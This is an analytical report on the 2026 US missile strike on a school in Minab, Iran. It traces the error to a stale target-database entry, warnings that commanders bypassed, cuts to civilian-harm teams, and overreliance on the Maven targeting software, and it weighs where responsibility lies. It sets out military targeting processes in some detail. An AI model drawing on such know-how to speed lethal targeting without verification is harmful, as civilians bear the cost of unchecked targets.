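The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two young sons died, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to fetch their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). A local media organisation with government ties sat in on the interview. He heard three or four explosions. Bloomberg later counted two Tomahawk cruise missile strikes on the school and its grounds, so the other blasts may have come from the base.

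The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore describe a video in which a missile resembling a Tomahawk hits the base while smoke rises from the direction of the school. A weapons analyst quoted in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said that no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawks. Israel denied any part in the strike. Within two weeks, American officials told reporters that a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault.

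The US has officially conceded much less. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to the television station KTNV. In June he said that "mistakes are made", the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, went a little further and testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

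The death toll is disputed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 people in total, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. The Washington Post attributed a total of at least 175 to the same media, and NPR reported at least 165. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter fiercely critical of the administration, cites Bloomberg's September figure of more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The lowest number comes from the rights group Hengaw, which had reportedly confirmed 58 victims by name after three weeks. This report's only source for that number is Iran Today (2026), an anonymous site hostile to Iran's government, and the number is a minimum because it counts only victims confirmed by name.

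### The database entry and the 2019 note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, called MIDB. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

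Satellite pictures show how out of date the entry was. In 2013 the school and the base shared a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and in December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

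Early sources disagreed about what planners thought they were hitting. One told The Washington Post that the US had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area and could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or the planners had mistaken the school for it. Cohen and colleagues reported preliminary findings that trace the mistake to coordinates Central Command had created from outdated DIA information, which makes a stray missile unlikely.

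### Warnings, approvals and a team of one

The planners never received the 2019 note, but they did receive a more general warning. In July, CNN reported that three sources had described alerts about old intelligence on Iranian targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these alerts were embedded in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

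According to CNN's account, as relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts had time to update only the most urgent entries, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which move and directly threaten American forces. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, including the school's, and some contained information that was ten years old.

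Refreshing the data on launchers first was sensible. But buildings don't move, so commanders could have left those with unrefreshed data off the first day's list. They might reply that surprise lasts only a day, and that a base full of people and boats in the morning may be empty by night. That is a good reason to check quickly, which was possible. The US hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). At one hour per target, 42 analysts could have rechecked all of them in two 12-hour shifts. Some targets take far more than an hour to check, but a school with a painted playground and an online business listing probably does not.

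The military also had specialists for this kind of check. After a series of strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress directed the Pentagon in 2019 to reduce such casualties. The resulting teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and compile no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026) add in *Clarification*, a note on an Associated Press story, that a Pentagon office was discussing how to update outdated no-strike lists. Ten specialists could not have studied 1,000 targets closely either, but they could have compared the target list with a current map of schools.

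People still had to approve the strike. Normally, planners nominate a target, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the strike on the school. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If the lawyer and the commander both relied on the same false entry, their approvals added little protection.

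### Maven's part in the campaign

Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates attack plans, including the munitions, according to a Pentagon official's talk described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post reported that during planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's Claude runs inside Maven and summarises documents. Sources told CNN's Lyngaas that Claude helped flag potential targets in Iran, but CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used it for the school strike.

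It is uncertain whether Maven suggested the school as a target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site had probably been on American lists already, but planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and the newspaper could not establish whether the school was one of them. The answer affects how misleading the software was. If Maven only displayed and ranked an old target, it passed on an error that people had made. If it proposed the school as a new target based on the old entry, a commander could easily have mistaken ten-year-old information for a new discovery.

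### What Semafor and Bloomberg reported

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in March, largely cleared AI of blame. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, thought the base was a "deliberate target", one that planners select long in advance, and that analysts had missed both the new walls and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error because it can search far more material than people can.

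The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) also blames the institution. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians.

Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut hours of work to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

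The two reports mostly explain different things. Semafor's sources describe how people left the building on a military list for many years, while Bloomberg's describe why nobody caught the error in February. Even the AI failing that Bloomberg reports is partly human, since staff relied on the software for a check that, according to its supplier, it was not responsible for.

Later reporting weakens part of Semafor's account. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, but if CNN's sources are right, a warning in the databases gave them a reason. He also wrote that the speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", six months before officials from the review described the staff's reliance on Maven. But "overreliance on AI" is a convenient finding for commanders who had bypassed warnings. Until the Pentagon publishes the report,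 outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

### From the database to the state

The DIA intended its database as a starting point for planners, who were supposed to update an entry before using it. The danger of outdated entries was foreseeable, because government auditors had criticised the system in 2020 and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s had been 10 or 20 years old. The agency displayed warnings but left at least two intelligence databases unconnected to the official one. In public, it first deferred to the Pentagon and later said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

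Singapore's two categories, developers and users, have no obvious place for the owner of a database. The DIA did not build Maven or fire the missiles. It fits best as a user because it is part of the American military, but a company that sold the same data as part of a targeting product would probably count as a developer.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may correctly describe its task, but the company could surely foresee stale data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says he has warned since the project's early days that supplying current and accurate data is the biggest challenge. Palantir's responsibility therefore depends largely on what it told Central Command. If it clearly stated in the training materials that Maven did not check the age of an entry, it did most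 of what it owed. But it shares the blame if its staff knew that users expected such checks and did not tell them otherwise.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to find flaws in intelligence that human reviewers had missed. Erfan treats this as a sign that the lack of such functions had contributed to the strike. The addition shows that the check was technically possible, but not that the company had been careless. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

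The integrators, who connected Maven to the military's data, were presumably Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. They could have made the software refuse any entry marked for updating. Public accounts do not establish whether people working in Maven could see these warnings, and neither organisation has publicly settled the question. If the integrators left the warnings out, they removed the one signal that might have stopped the strike. If Maven displayed them, more of the responsibility lies with the people who bypassed them.

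The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 did the difficult part of the job and deserves little blame for the missing link between two systems. Analysts who later reviewed the building without correcting its entry have more to explain. The analysts of February 2026 had a deadline they did not set and instructions to work on other targets first. Their failure to check is simple to describe, which makes them the easiest people to blame, and they could become the "moral crumple zone" of this case.

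The commanders who bypassed the warnings probably have the most to answer for. They did not need to know about the school to foresee an accident. Suppose 500 of the first day's targets had old entries, and one in 200 of those sites had since become civilian. The chance of hitting at least one civilian site is

$$1-0.995^{500}\approx 0.92$$

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why bypassing the warnings for a whole list is worse than approving any single target on it. An officer who approved only the school may have seen a risk of half a percent. Whoever waived the checks for all 500 accepted a likely disaster. In their defence, a warning attached to every Iranian target does not show which ones are dangerous. The right response was to refresh the entries or postpone the strikes. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

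Above the commanders, Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection teams, and Pentagon leaders demanded targets faster than analysts could check them. The US could be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions even if nobody identifies the guilty officer. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to attack on such old intelligence "inexcusable". Amnesty International (2026) described when the strike would count as recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack, which states must investigate as a war crime. It also told Iran to move civilians away from military sites to the extent feasible, though being beside a base does not make a school a lawful target. Erfan writes that the UN considers the strike a likely war crime, but one line in a partisan newsletter is weak evidence for such a serious finding.

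### The investigation nobody can read

American forces normally assess a strike's results in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, they had completed the first two, which indicated that the US was responsible. The DIA usually carries out the third, a deeper review of all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

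A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the separate investigation by an officer outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage because the DIA and others might have been involved in the mistake. That concern about independence is reasonable, but in April the officer submitted findings to Central Command, one of the organisations under scrutiny, which kept them. The official said the delay allowed further examination of failures that went back years.

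Two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Trump would not commit to releasing one, and told Fox News that he doubted anyone could ever say what happened. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. News coverage up to then mentions no disciplinary action.

Secrecy can also cause further accidents. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could read what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders continued to attack Iran. By the end of the war's first month the US had struck 13,000 targets, so other outdated entries in the database could have led to the same mistake many times.

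### Whether any behaviour was emergent

Nothing in the public evidence suggests that the Minab school strike resulted from emergent behaviour. A crucial input was false, and several people had predicted that old data would cause problems. Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the AI systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

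The strike could be described as emergent behaviour of the organisation. A fast planning tool, an old database, a reduced staff and a demand for targets each had an explanation, and together they produced a result that nobody wanted. That description is fair, but the combined effect was predictable, because using a target list faster without also correcting it faster is likely to mean acting on more wrong entries.

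The unreleased evidence could change this answer. If Claude summarised a file on the base and omitted a warning, or if Maven raised the site's priority for reasons no one can reconstruct, the software would have contributed its own error. Investigators would need the system's logs to rule this out. Maven's roughly 60% accuracy at recognising objects in images is relevant only if someone had asked it to examine the school.

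If Maven did its stated job on false data, a rule that holds developers responsible for all harm within the intended use would place the whole responsibility on Palantir, whose software worked, and none on the commanders. If the intended use required every entry to have passed a recent review, the commanders would bear the whole responsibility instead, because an attack based on a ten-year-old entry would fall outside that use. Singapore's wording makes both parties responsible for the outcome. Palantir would at least have to explain what it knew about its customer's expectations, even if it deserved no blame for the entry.

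On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the failure to correct the entry in 2019 scores 1, because correcting it would have prevented the strike without any other change. A better Maven might not have saved the children, since an alert would have helped only if commanders had heeded it, and they had already bypassed other alerts. The absence of an alert therefore scores 1/2, unless the alert would have been specific enough to change their minds. A warning that the building had a playground would have been much harder to dismiss than a notice that the entry needed an update.

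### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military has added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

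There is a case for using more AI to check targets, even after an accident that investigators partly attribute to overreliance on AI. Suppose two of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and the software catches 90% of such errors but wrongly flags 5% of the other targets. Analysts would have about 52 flagged files to review instead of 1,000, and could spend an hour on each. But there would be about a 20% chance that the remaining 948 included a civilian site such as a school, and staff would have even more reason than before to assume that Maven had checked them.

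The changes also affect Palantir's responsibility. In February, the company could say that finding flaws in the intelligence was not its job. Maven now has functions for finding them, so missing a playground may be a failure at a stated task, and developers' duties of testing and disclosure should cover such failures.

Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an error that it finds could remain there for people who use other tools. Better detection would also have little effect on a commander in a hurry. The simplest safeguard needs no AI. The software could block every target whose entry is past its review date until a named officer signs a reason for using it. This rule would slow some urgent attacks, but it would record who bypassed a warning and why.

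### Maven's first years in Somalia

The reforms assume that AI can reduce harm to civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, looked for signs of this in Maven's early use and found none. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation in partnership with The Intercept, examines Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017 at a base used by American special forces. Its algorithms had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction.

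The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot compare assisted strikes with the rest. A rise in harm after Maven's arrival could also have other causes, such as Trump's decision in March 2017 to relax the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. More strikes can also increase the number that harm civilians, even if each strike is less likely to do so. If 20% of 20 strikes a year harm civilians, there are four harmful strikes, but if 12% of 50 do, there are six. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer than for the claim that Maven caused the additional harm.

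Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's part is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the commander had to decide whether the people in it were a threat.
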